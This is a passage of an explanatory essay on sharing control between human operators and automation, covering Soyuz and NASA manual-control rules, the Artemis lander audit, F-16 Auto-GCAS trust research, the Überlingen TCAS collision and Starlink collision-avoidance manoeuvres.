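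The calculation also assumes that the pilot's chances do not depend on how the automatic system failed. On Soyuz 15 the automatic approaches used up the propellant needed for a manual one, and on Soyuz 8 the failure of Igla also left the pilot without measurements. A pilot who flies only after failures gets the hardest approaches and little real practice. A manual backup is as useful as the calculation suggests only if it has its own instruments, enough propellant and a crew that trains for it.

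### The rule in 2026

Russian crews still worked by this rule in 2026. After the cargo ship Progress MS-33 reached orbit on 22 March, one of the two antennas of its Kurs docking radar failed to deploy. Two days later the crew of the International Space Station docked the ship using TORU, the remote control system that Tsibliyev had used. They docked about six minutes late, based on the planned and actual times in *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS* (Zak, 2026).

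The successful docking of MS-33 shows that the backup works when everyone knows in advance that it will be needed. The crew receiving MS-33 knew about the antenna well before the approach began, whereas the crew of Soyuz 15 had to detect a fault while their ship was accelerating towards a station. The docking is therefore little evidence of how quickly the receiving crew could have taken over from a radar that failed in the last 300 m.

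On 19 September Progress MS-35 docked automatically using Kurs. Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina stood by to take over but did not have to, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* (2026).

Cosmonauts now train for this role under more varied conditions than Beregovoi or the crew of Soyuz 25 did. Jin (2026), in *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automation lets you down"), describes an examination on 13 August of a cosmonaut preparing to fly and his backup. Each used TORU to dock a simulated Progress four times, at different ports, in sunlight and in shadow. They had to recognise faults, report them and deal with them on their own, and the examiners also assessed how well they communicated with the ground. The examination covers most of what went wrong in 1968 and 1977. It cannot fully reproduce the problem of monitoring, because candidates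 expect faults, unlike a crew watching yet another normal docking.

### What NASA requires of designers

The Russian rule limits when a crew may take over, while NASA's main rule is a design requirement that the crew be able to take over. A spacecraft with both human and automatic control, such as Orion, can satisfy both rules.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a presentation on the history of the agency's standards for crewed spacecraft, reports that in 1998 NASA required that a crew be able to take manual control in every phase of flight, and that later versions relaxed this requirement for launch. A rocket climbing through the atmosphere has to keep to a narrow path or the air may overheat it or break it up, so a pilot could only follow the computer's instructions by hand. American crews could steer the Saturn rockets and the space shuttle by hand during launch, but none ever did, and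 flight rules forbade shuttle crews to try in the first 90 seconds.

In its 2023 standard, NASA defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and control the craft directly. Guidance software works out where the craft should go, and flight control software turns that into thruster firings. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and command any path that the flight control system can produce. NASA does not accept a design in which the crew can only choose among options that the automatic guidance offers. The Soviet L1 would probably not have met this definition, because its manual system let cosmonauts select only from preset programs and they had no access to the main computer.

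NASA adds that manual control is not safe without displays, windows or other means of seeing what the craft is doing, as Tsibliyev's approach in 1997 showed. Engineers must test these aids in a cockpit. When an uncrewed ship manoeuvres close to a crewed one, the standard requires that the crew at least be able to tell it to stop, continue or break away. These commands need far less skill than TORU, and stopping or breaking away would often prevent a collision.

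The standard favours automatic control in some cases. A crew may override high-level software only if switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. If a rocket is about to fail during launch, the system must start the escape automatically, because a person would be too slow. The crew and the ground must also be able to start it.

Even after something else has failed, a spacecraft must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, such as Beregovoi's belt or foot touching the hand controller. In 2003 NASA demanded protection against two human errors of any kind. The agency's crew office objected that similar protection on the International Space Station had been overbearing and did little for safety, since it complicated the system and so led to other errors. NASA narrowed the rule to accidental actions in 2005 and reduced the minimum from two to one in 2008.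 The crew office, which represents the astronauts, had a good argument for fewer safeguards, because every lock or confirmation that prevents a wrong command also delays a right one, as the people who told Gagarin his code had understood.

### Exceptions for commercial spacecraft

NASA has not applied its manual-control requirement uniformly. It gave SpaceX a waiver for Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. According to ArcaMax, Dragon has made all its dockings there autonomously. Boeing's Starliner kept manual control, and on its first flight with a crew, in 2024, it lost its ability to manoeuvre as it neared the station. It regained control before docking, but NASA later classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. ArcaMax credits the manual controls with helping the astronauts cope.

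Dragon's dockings show that its automation works well, but not what its crew could do if the automation failed. Starliner shows that manual control can matter when equipment fails. It does not show that a pilot can always rescue such a flight, because manual control also requires working thrusters.

NASA now faces the same decision for the two landers that will take astronauts to the Moon, a version of SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. On 10 March 2026 NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of both contracts. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the auditors found NASA and SpaceX disagreed over whether Starship was meeting the manual control requirement, and that NASA's tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control. A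 later article, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, says the dispute is about the crew's ability to override automatic systems during the descent.

At the critical design review, engineers settle the details of a design before they build it. The auditors worried that if the two sides had not agreed by then, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make expensive late changes. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to keep to the schedule. The schedule would then determine how much control the crew has, much as the need to fit in a spacewalk determined where Belyayev's controls went.

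*The Mars Tax*, an opinion article in The Space Review critical of Starship, says the auditors supported manual control by noting that crews had used backup manual controls in all six Apollo landings. This evidence is relevant but dated, because the Apollo lander's computer could not detect craters or boulders, and a modern lander can carry sensors that do. Even under manual control, the computer steadied the craft and adjusted the engine while the commander chose where to go. The landings show that a pilot's judgement was useful with the technology of 1969 to 1972, but not whether a pilot would improve on a good automatic system today.

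A stronger argument is that NASA will know little about that system before it carries people. SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before astronauts boarded the crewed one. For Starship, NASA requires one uncrewed demonstration landing, and a lander that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing. The demonstration craft will also weigh less than the crewed one, and it need not carry the life-support systems or the elevator to the surface.

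A crew also has fewer options when a landing fails than when a docking fails. A ship that approaches a station badly can usually back away and try again if it has propellant. A descending lander has minutes to land or return to orbit. NASA could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon's surface, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. That is a reason to give the crew a backup, but with so little time, a crew that has only been watching would be in the same position as the Soyuz 15 crew. Manual controls that meet the standard will help little unless the crew can also tell early enough that the automatic landing is going wrong.

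The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. In October 2026 NASA had not yet chosen a lander for the first landing, planned for 2028, and intended to wait for test results, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

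## Measured trust: pilots and operators who share control with machines

A crew that has only been watching a computer may take over from it too late. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and gives back control once the danger has passed. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

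### How Auto-GCAS decides

Many fighter pilots have died by flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, some because they lost their sense of which way was up and others because they passed out in a hard turn. According to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

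Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that these warnings were prone to false alarms, that an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and that a conscious one might misread them or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself. It uses the aircraft's position, motion and performance data, together with a digital terrain map, to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

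The height this takes depends heavily on the dive. Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 m/s. Of the 5 g, roughly 1 g goes to counter gravity, which leaves 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc with a radius of 200²/39.2, or about 1,020 m. To level out from a dive at angle θ, it needs

1,020 × (1 − cos θ) metres,

which is about 15 m for a dive of 10 degrees, 137 m for 30 degrees and 510 m for 60 degrees. A system that stepped in at a fixed height of 250 m would interrupt the pilot in the shallow dive for no reason and would be too late to save the one in the steep dive. Earlier designers had used height above the ground to judge whether an intervention would annoy pilots. The designers of Auto-GCAS used time instead.

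### Why it waits until the last moment

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a fighter pilot often has good reason to fly fast and low. If the system took control during an attack that was going well, it could spoil the mission, and the pilot might switch it off for good. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent a few crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds that had happened before.

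To find out how late an intervention had to come to avoid being a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the point where an intervention stops being a nuisance and the last point where a recovery would still clear the ground.

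In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 100 m of height every second. If a pilot would pull up at 250 m, and the recovery takes 137 m, the budget is

(250 − 137) / 100 = 1.1 seconds.

All the system's errors have to fit within that second. A 50 m error in the terrain map uses up half of it. If the aircraft is banked and takes a second to roll level, that uses up another 100 m. A less accurate system would have to act sooner, when pilots would still regard it as a nuisance.

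Unwanted activations damage trust so much because real emergencies are rare. Auto-GCAS has made about one save a year, and Lockheed Martin says more than 600 F-16s carried it at one stage. If each made 200 flights a year (an invented figure), that would be about 120,000 flights. A system that interfered needlessly on one flight in a thousand would do so about 120 times for every save, so almost every pilot's only experience of it would be needless interference.

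A similar system for docking spacecraft would face a harder problem. By the rough calculation for the Mir collision, Progress M-34 needed about 365 m to stop, but Tsibliyev did not see that it was moving too fast until it was about 250 m from the station. An automatic brake would have had to act while the approach still looked normal to him, and he might well have mistaken a correct intervention for a false alarm. The F-16 test pilots wanted to pull up before the last possible moment, so the system could wait until after they would have acted and still prevent a crash, but a docking pilot without good instruments may not want to brake until it is too late.

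### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

On 2 December 2026 Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, said the ground-collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 lives and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get an American system that prevents collisions with the ground"). She was announcing that Israel would install the system, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, most recently in July 2020.

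These counts come from organisations that built the system, one of which sells it. Counting a "save" also requires a judgement about what the pilot would have done without the system. In the first save, in 2014, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He might have pulled up in time himself, but with so little time left that is unlikely. There was no such doubt in 2016, when a foreign trainee flying with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The system began to level the aircraft, and the pilot came round and pulled harder. Warnings alone could not have saved him unless he had woken sooner.

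### From resistance to acceptance

Engineers had been working on Auto-GCAS since 1983 or earlier. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, reports that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Pilots had reason to expect false alarms from collision warnings, so their resistance was not simply prejudice.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for between 20 minutes and an hour each, after an online survey. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and they became much more accepting of it once they had seen that it did. They also trusted it because they had seen how reliably it worked and because they recognised its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull at 5 g, which pilots learn to do themselves. The pilots said the display in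 front of them helped them anticipate the manoeuvre, because it shows two arrowheads that move together as a collision comes closer and meet when the system is about to act.

The engineers Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) similarly attribute the system's success to its technical solutions and to the closely matched outlooks of the engineers and test pilots. Soviet cosmonauts had asked for this kind of influence on the design of their spacecraft but seldom got it.

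Test pilots are not typical users, however, because they help to shape a system and see it work many times under controlled conditions, while an ordinary pilot may never experience a real activation. Several of the researchers also worked for the organisations that had developed Auto-GCAS. The interviews recorded the reasons pilots gave for their trust, which may differ from its actual causes. Measuring how much each feature contributed would require an experiment, for example with the arrowheads turned off for half the pilots.

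The Air Force therefore extended the research to squadrons in ordinary service. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and sent out a large survey. Slides published by the National Academies give a sample of about 500 F-16 pilots for 2015 to 2018. In the first year, researchers asked pilots how their opinions had developed, what stories they had heard about the system and whether it had changed how they flew (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*). The stories matter because, with one save a year among hundreds of aircraft, most pilots can only hear about the system's successes from others.

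### Sharing control of a robot arm

Auto-GCAS and the pilot take turns flying, but in other systems a person and a computer steer at the same time, and the machine follows a blend of their commands. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory*, tested how this affects trust. Their 24 volunteers, aged 18 to 32, used a hand controller to steer a robot arm in the next room, which they saw only on a screen. The tip of the arm had to follow a moving target along a wavy path for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they tapped a rhythm from memory, which was meant to show how much attention they had to spare.

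The commanded position of the arm was

u = γ × (robot's command) + (1 − γ) × (person's command),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. Everyone worked with low shares (0 and 0.2) and high shares (0.6 and 0.8), half of them in the opposite order. The volunteers knew that the share might change but not what it was. The main analysis compared γ = 0.2 with γ = 0.8:

| | Robot's share 0.2 | Robot's share 0.8 |
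|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error | 2.16 cm | 0.83 cm |
| Reported trust in the robot | Lower | Higher |
| Reported workload | Higher | Lower |
| Rhythm errors and pupil measurements | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The arm followed the path much better when the robot had more control, which was almost inevitable because the robot's controller knew the path exactly. If the robot's command was perfect and the arm obeyed exactly, the formula implies that the remaining error was the person's own error multiplied by (1 − γ). On those assumptions, the volunteers' commands were off by 2.16/0.8, or 2.7 cm, when they had most of the control, and by 0.83/0.2, or 4.2 cm, when the robot did. They may have tried less hard when the robot had most of the control. They may also have pushed the controller further because their corrections had so little effect, or the arm may have lagged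 slightly behind its commands. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Trust was lower when tracking was worse, with a correlation of −0.56. Pan and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot less when they struggled to follow the path, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears because it combines the results from both settings. Based on the published averages and spreads, about 84 percent of the variation in tracking error was between the two settings, and 16 percent was between people at the same setting. The correlation therefore mostly reflects that the volunteers tracked better and reported more trust when the robot had more control. Testing whether people who do badly blame the machine would require comparing good and bad performers at the same setting.

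It is still plausible that people under pressure lose trust in a machine because their own control is going badly. After the collision with Mir, Tsibliyev told the ground that the Progress had not braked, although its thrusters had been working. People who lose trust in this way may reject the machine's help when they need it most. But the evidence that Hobbs and colleagues cite suggests that overloaded operators tend to rely on an automatic aid even if they distrust it. The robot arm experiment cannot settle the question, because the volunteers could not choose how much control to give the robot, the robot was always accurate, and nothing was at stake. A spacecraft crew could avoid some of the problem by agreeing before an approach, while nobody is struggling, on when the computer should take over.

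### What designers of space robots say about operators

In November 2023, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from five space companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick* about how much autonomy to give a robot. Most were engineers who had become managers. Some trusted human operators less than automatic systems because they could not predict what a person would do when forced to decide quickly. They worried that an operator might waste propellant, send a command that increased the risk, or leave the automatic system unable to continue. One did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another would not trust operators' decisions until they had developed a feeling for how things move in space. McDivitt's chase on Gemini IV showed much the same need.

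The same people sometimes gave operators more control than they thought wise. One company let people abort its robot's operations to increase their trust, although aborting at the wrong moment could increase the danger. For example, a craft that aborts halfway through braking may still hit its target. On another mission, the designers gave astronauts tasks that the machine could do without help, to make them feel involved. The Soviet doctors similarly wanted to keep Gagarin busy, though they worried more about fear than boredom.

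All five interviewees still valued human decisions, as Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) had noted in a shorter account, *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*. The interviewee who feared for the propellant also said that people sometimes understand a situation more fully than a computer can. Another thought it worthwhile to have someone on the ground check what a satellite's sensors reported, a check that might have kept DART from hitting its target. One interviewee described autonomy as "spending $100 to save a nickel", while others expected it to pay for itself over several missions.

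Five interviews can show that some people hold a view and the reasons they give for it, but not how common the view is. If 55 percent of the profession held a view, all five people in a random sample would hold it about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If a fifth of the profession held it, nobody in the sample would hold it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through online professional channels, and a single researcher sorted the answers into themes.

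The interviewees were also mostly the people who decide how much control operators get. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, and Smith and colleagues recommend interviewing more operators. An operator might blame the same wasted propellant on a bad display or late training, as Beregovoi did. The interviews are good evidence that some designers today distrust operators for the reasons Soviet engineers gave in the 1960s, but not that the operators deserve it.

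### Too little trust and too much

The ASASI presentation includes a possible case of undertrust, the March 2015 crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter in fog off Florida that killed seven US Marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard. It uses the crash to examine why crews are reluctant to use automation. An autopilot does not need a view of the horizon, without which a pilot easily becomes disoriented. The crew may have distrusted the automation, but they did not survive to explain their choice. People also fail to use a system because they have practised too little with it or are too busy to set it up.

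The clearest spacecraft case of overtrust is Soyuz 15. Its crew and controllers let Igla make a second approach just after it had nearly driven the ship into the station. But the crew needed permission to do anything else, so they may have relied on Igla without trusting it.

Auto-GCAS could lead to a different kind of overtrust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. A pilot interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reported flying more conservatively in aircraft that could not recover from a spin, so some pilots might plausibly take more risks in aircraft that can recover by themselves.

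The harm from overtrust depends on how reliable the system is. If Auto-GCAS prevents 98 of every 100 crashes, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often to cancel out its benefit. With a system that prevented 80 of every 100, five times as often would be enough. If pilots take similar risks with both, overtrust can therefore do more harm with a moderately reliable system than with a very reliable one, but pilots may take more risks with the more reliable system.

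### Judging trust by what people do

Most of these studies used questionnaires to measure how much people trusted a machine. Asking people is the only direct way to learn about an attitude, but their answers can differ from other measures. In the robot arm experiment, volunteers reported a lower workload when the robot had more control, yet neither their tapping nor their pupils showed a clear change. Reported trust could differ just as much from what people would do with a working override button.

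The strongest argument for measuring reliance is that accidents depend on actions. Auto-GCAS protects even a pilot who says he distrusts it, provided he leaves it on. But actions also need interpretation. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the first emergency use of a Garmin system that lands a light aircraft by itself. The system switched itself on when the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they let it fly them to an airport near Denver because of cloud, mountains and ice. A log would show complete reliance, but only the pilots' explanation shows that they were comparing the machine with their own chances in bad conditions. They might well have taken over on a clear day.

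Leaving Auto-GCAS on is weak evidence that a pilot trusts it, because doing so has no downside for the pilot until the system intervenes. Better evidence would be whether pilots override it when it intervenes, and whether they fly closer to the ground than they did before they had it. The second measurement would also detect overtrust, which pilots may be unwilling to admit in an interview.

Trust also changes during use, so a questionnaire at the end can miss those changes. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 hours of test flights with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, and they argue that the usual models of trust are too static to capture such changes. Pan and colleagues found that answers to a single question, "How much do you trust the robot?", had a correlation of 0.87 with a longer questionnaire. An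 operator could answer that one question several times in a session while the computer logged every override.

Researchers can learn little about calibration from even a full log of overrides unless it also records when the machine was wrong. Suppose two operators each watch 100 automatic approaches, ten of which are going wrong, and each takes over ten times. The first takes over in nine bad approaches and one good one, the second in one bad approach and nine good ones. They rely on the automation equally often and might give the same answers on a questionnaire, but the second operator lets nine failures continue and interrupts nine approaches that needed no help. Researchers can distinguish the two only in a simulator or a test where they know whether the automation was working in each approach.

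## When another operator's decision cannot be predicted: Überlingen and Starlink

A pilot who wrongly overrides Auto-GCAS still knows where the ground will be. When two steered vehicles are on a collision course, each operator also has to allow for what the other will do, because a manoeuvre that would have worked on its own can cause a crash if the other vehicle manoeuvres too. Two aircraft collided in this way over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. Satellite operators face the same problem whenever two working satellites approach each other.

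### Why a correct manoeuvre can fail

Suppose two vehicles at the same height are heading for the same point, and each can move 100 m up or down before they meet.

| | B goes up | B goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes up** | Collision | They pass 200 m apart |
| **A goes down** | They pass 200 m apart | Collision |

If B kept its course, A could go either way and miss it by 100 m. But if both operators move and each picks a direction at random, they pick the same direction half the time and collide. Skill in flying does not reduce this risk, and a shared habit increases it. If each operator goes up 80 percent of the time, they collide 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

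An agreed rule that A goes up and B goes down removes the risk as long as both keep to it. Suppose that each operator independently breaks the rule with probability e and goes the other way. They collide when exactly one of them breaks it, which has a probability of

2e(1 − e).

If each operator breaks the rule 5 percent of the time, they collide in the 9.5 percent of cases where only one breaks it. If both break it, they pass safely by luck. An operator who always obeys still collides whenever the other disobeys.

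Another rule would be that A moves and B holds its course. The vehicles then pass only 100 m apart, but A can choose either direction. However, avoiding the collision depends entirely on A, and B's operator has to take no action while a collision approaches.

### How airliners agree on a direction

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates each aircraft's distance, direction and height from the replies. If another aircraft comes too close, the crew first hear a warning to look for traffic. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

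When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange their choices by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This is the agreed rule from the example, which the computers work out anew for each encounter. But the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, and each crew hears only its own instruction.

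### The last minute at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed at 36,000 feet (about 11 km), and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

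Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard the traffic warning. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute, and the commander had just said he could see it. Seven seconds after the warning, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in charge of the flight, told the commander to go down.

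The Tupolev's commander pushed the control column forward 36 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were about 13 km apart. In the same second, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds later.

A copilot with no official duties on the flight, sitting behind the Tupolev's commander, pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The commander pulled the column back for a moment, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller, who had heard no reply to his first instruction, repeated it. He added that the traffic was at the crew's two o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was to the left. The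 commander pushed the column forward again.

From then on the two aircraft descended together. In the TCAS data, their heights never differed by more than 128 feet (39 m), the smallest difference the data could show. The Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend faster. Thirteen seconds before the collision, they reported their descent to the controller, but he was busy with a third aircraft on another frequency and did not hear them. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb faster, and the copilot again pointed out that they were being instructed to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

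The Boeing lost about 340 m of height after its RA, so by a rough calculation the aircraft would have passed about that far apart if the Tupolev had only stayed level. If the Tupolev's crew had started to climb after five seconds, the reaction time that the rules assume, and had reached the usual climb rate of 7.6 m/s, they would have added about 220 m to that separation. The Tupolev's descent would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing's captain had ignored TCAS and stayed level.

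The controller and the TCAS computers selected directions independently. The controller did not know which way TCAS would send the Tupolev, and if he had told it to climb, just as late, his instruction would have matched the one from TCAS.

### Who was to blame

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against their RA. To keep the required separation, the controller would have had to act at least a minute earlier.

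He had been controlling traffic alone because the other controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual warning of conflicts was missing from his screen. The main telephone lines were also switched off, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to call him but could not get through.

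The Tupolev's instructor also had reasons for his decision. His flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although it prohibited manoeuvres against an RA. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The crew had learned about the system in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU concluded that the instructor's decision was understandable from his point of view and listed the contradictory rules among the underlying causes of the accident.

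The instructor may have been comparing how well the controller and the computer could see the traffic. By that standard, it was reasonable to prefer a controller who had radar and spoke urgently. But the instructor also needed to know what the Boeing would do, and only TCAS had coordinated with the Boeing, so he could have trusted the controller the right amount and still made the wrong choice. The BFU thought he might not have known that TCAS would normally give the other crew the opposite instruction.

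In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow an RA whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. Pilots now have this duty, as the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms. Engineers also changed TCAS. The version now mandatory in Europe checks whether both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, and can reverse its instructions so that the crew who obeyed move away from the crew who did not.

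### How often pilots comply

The newest detailed figures for Europe show that pilots often fail to respond correctly to RAs. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data to judge responses to 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. By the strict method in the industry's guidelines, pilots had responded correctly to 38 percent of them after eight seconds. By a more lenient method, they had responded correctly to 55 percent, and in another 31 percent they were moving in the right direction but too weakly.

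The gap between the methods is partly a matter of physics. The rules allow a pilot five seconds to react and then expect him to change his vertical speed by about 2.45 m/s each second. If his aircraft is climbing at 10 m/s when he is told to descend, after eight seconds it will still be climbing at

10 − 3 × 2.45 = 2.65 m/s.

A strict test can count a pilot as disobedient even when he has done everything right. The lenient method allows for this, but by either method pilots correctly followed at most a third of the instructions to climb or descend.

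For the coordination of two aircraft, the most important number is how many pilots go the wrong way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a warning from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), cites 34 percent, a figure from the strict method. The lenient method gives around 5 percent for instructions to climb or descend. By the formula 2e(1 − e), an error rate of 34 percent would put both aircraft on the same side in 45 percent of encounters, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A rate of 5 percent would do so in 9.5 percent. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses, and the example of the climbing aircraft supports them. Both aircraft received an RA in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters they recorded. In the rest, the other aircraft had no matching instruction for the pilot to contradict, though it could still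 move unexpectedly.

Pilots report better compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15 percent of RAs, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's commander could also see the Boeing, but at night an aircraft's lights hardly show whether it is about to climb or descend.

Manufacturers can also automate the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow RAs. This should reduce late and weak responses, but a crew determined to obey a controller could presumably still override it.

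### How satellites avoid each other

The crews at Überlingen had half a minute, whereas satellite operators usually have days. NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, from March 2021, describes the usual procedure. Operators send the predicted paths of their satellites, including planned manoeuvres, to a US military squadron. The squadron compares these paths with its catalogue of tracked objects, looking about a week ahead, and warns operators of close approaches, known as conjunctions. Because nobody knows the exact position of either object, the operator works with a probability of collision. At NASA, specialists assess each risk and plan a manoeuvre if necessary.

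SpaceX has automated the decision for Starlink, its fleet of internet satellites. It sends the warnings to the satellites, and each one calculates the risk and fires its thrusters if the risk is too high.

Early manoeuvres need very little propellant. By the equations for relative motion, a forward push of 0.1 m/s in a 90-minute orbit raises a satellite by about 340 m after 45 minutes. The same push one minute before the encounter would raise it by only 40 cm.

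Many operators move a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026), in its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives its own threshold as 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times as cautious. The number of manoeuvres has risen steeply:

| Six months to | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
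| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures are from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third is from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold around the time of the biggest jump. A growing fleet also makes more manoeuvres in total. For both reasons, the table does not show that space became four times as dangerous.

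Most of these manoeuvres are also far from narrow escapes. If each of the latest 207,152 had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented

207,152 × 0.0000003 = 0.06 collisions.

The true figure is probably higher, since many of the risks must have been well above the threshold. But at this level of caution the fleet averaged one manoeuvre every 76 seconds, which is too often for people to make the decisions by hand.

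### Aeolus, 2019: an answer that went out of date

In the last days of August 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) saw that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might collide with SpaceX's satellite Starlink 44. ESA's specialists decided such cases by hand. According to the European External Action Service's *SOS SOS SOS*, they contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August and learned that it did not plan to move its satellite. The risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening and later reached about 1 in 1,000. On Sunday ESA decided to act. On Monday morning Aeolus fired its thrusters three times, half an orbit before the possible collision, and passed above Starlink 44.

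*European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (Associated Press, 2019) presented this as SpaceX refusing to get out of the way. According to Gizmodo (2019), SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system had kept it from receiving the expected alert about the higher risk, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

Both accounts can be true. On Wednesday the risk was still below ESA's own threshold, so SpaceX's decision not to move was reasonable. The mistake was that nobody at SpaceX reconsidered it as the risk rose.

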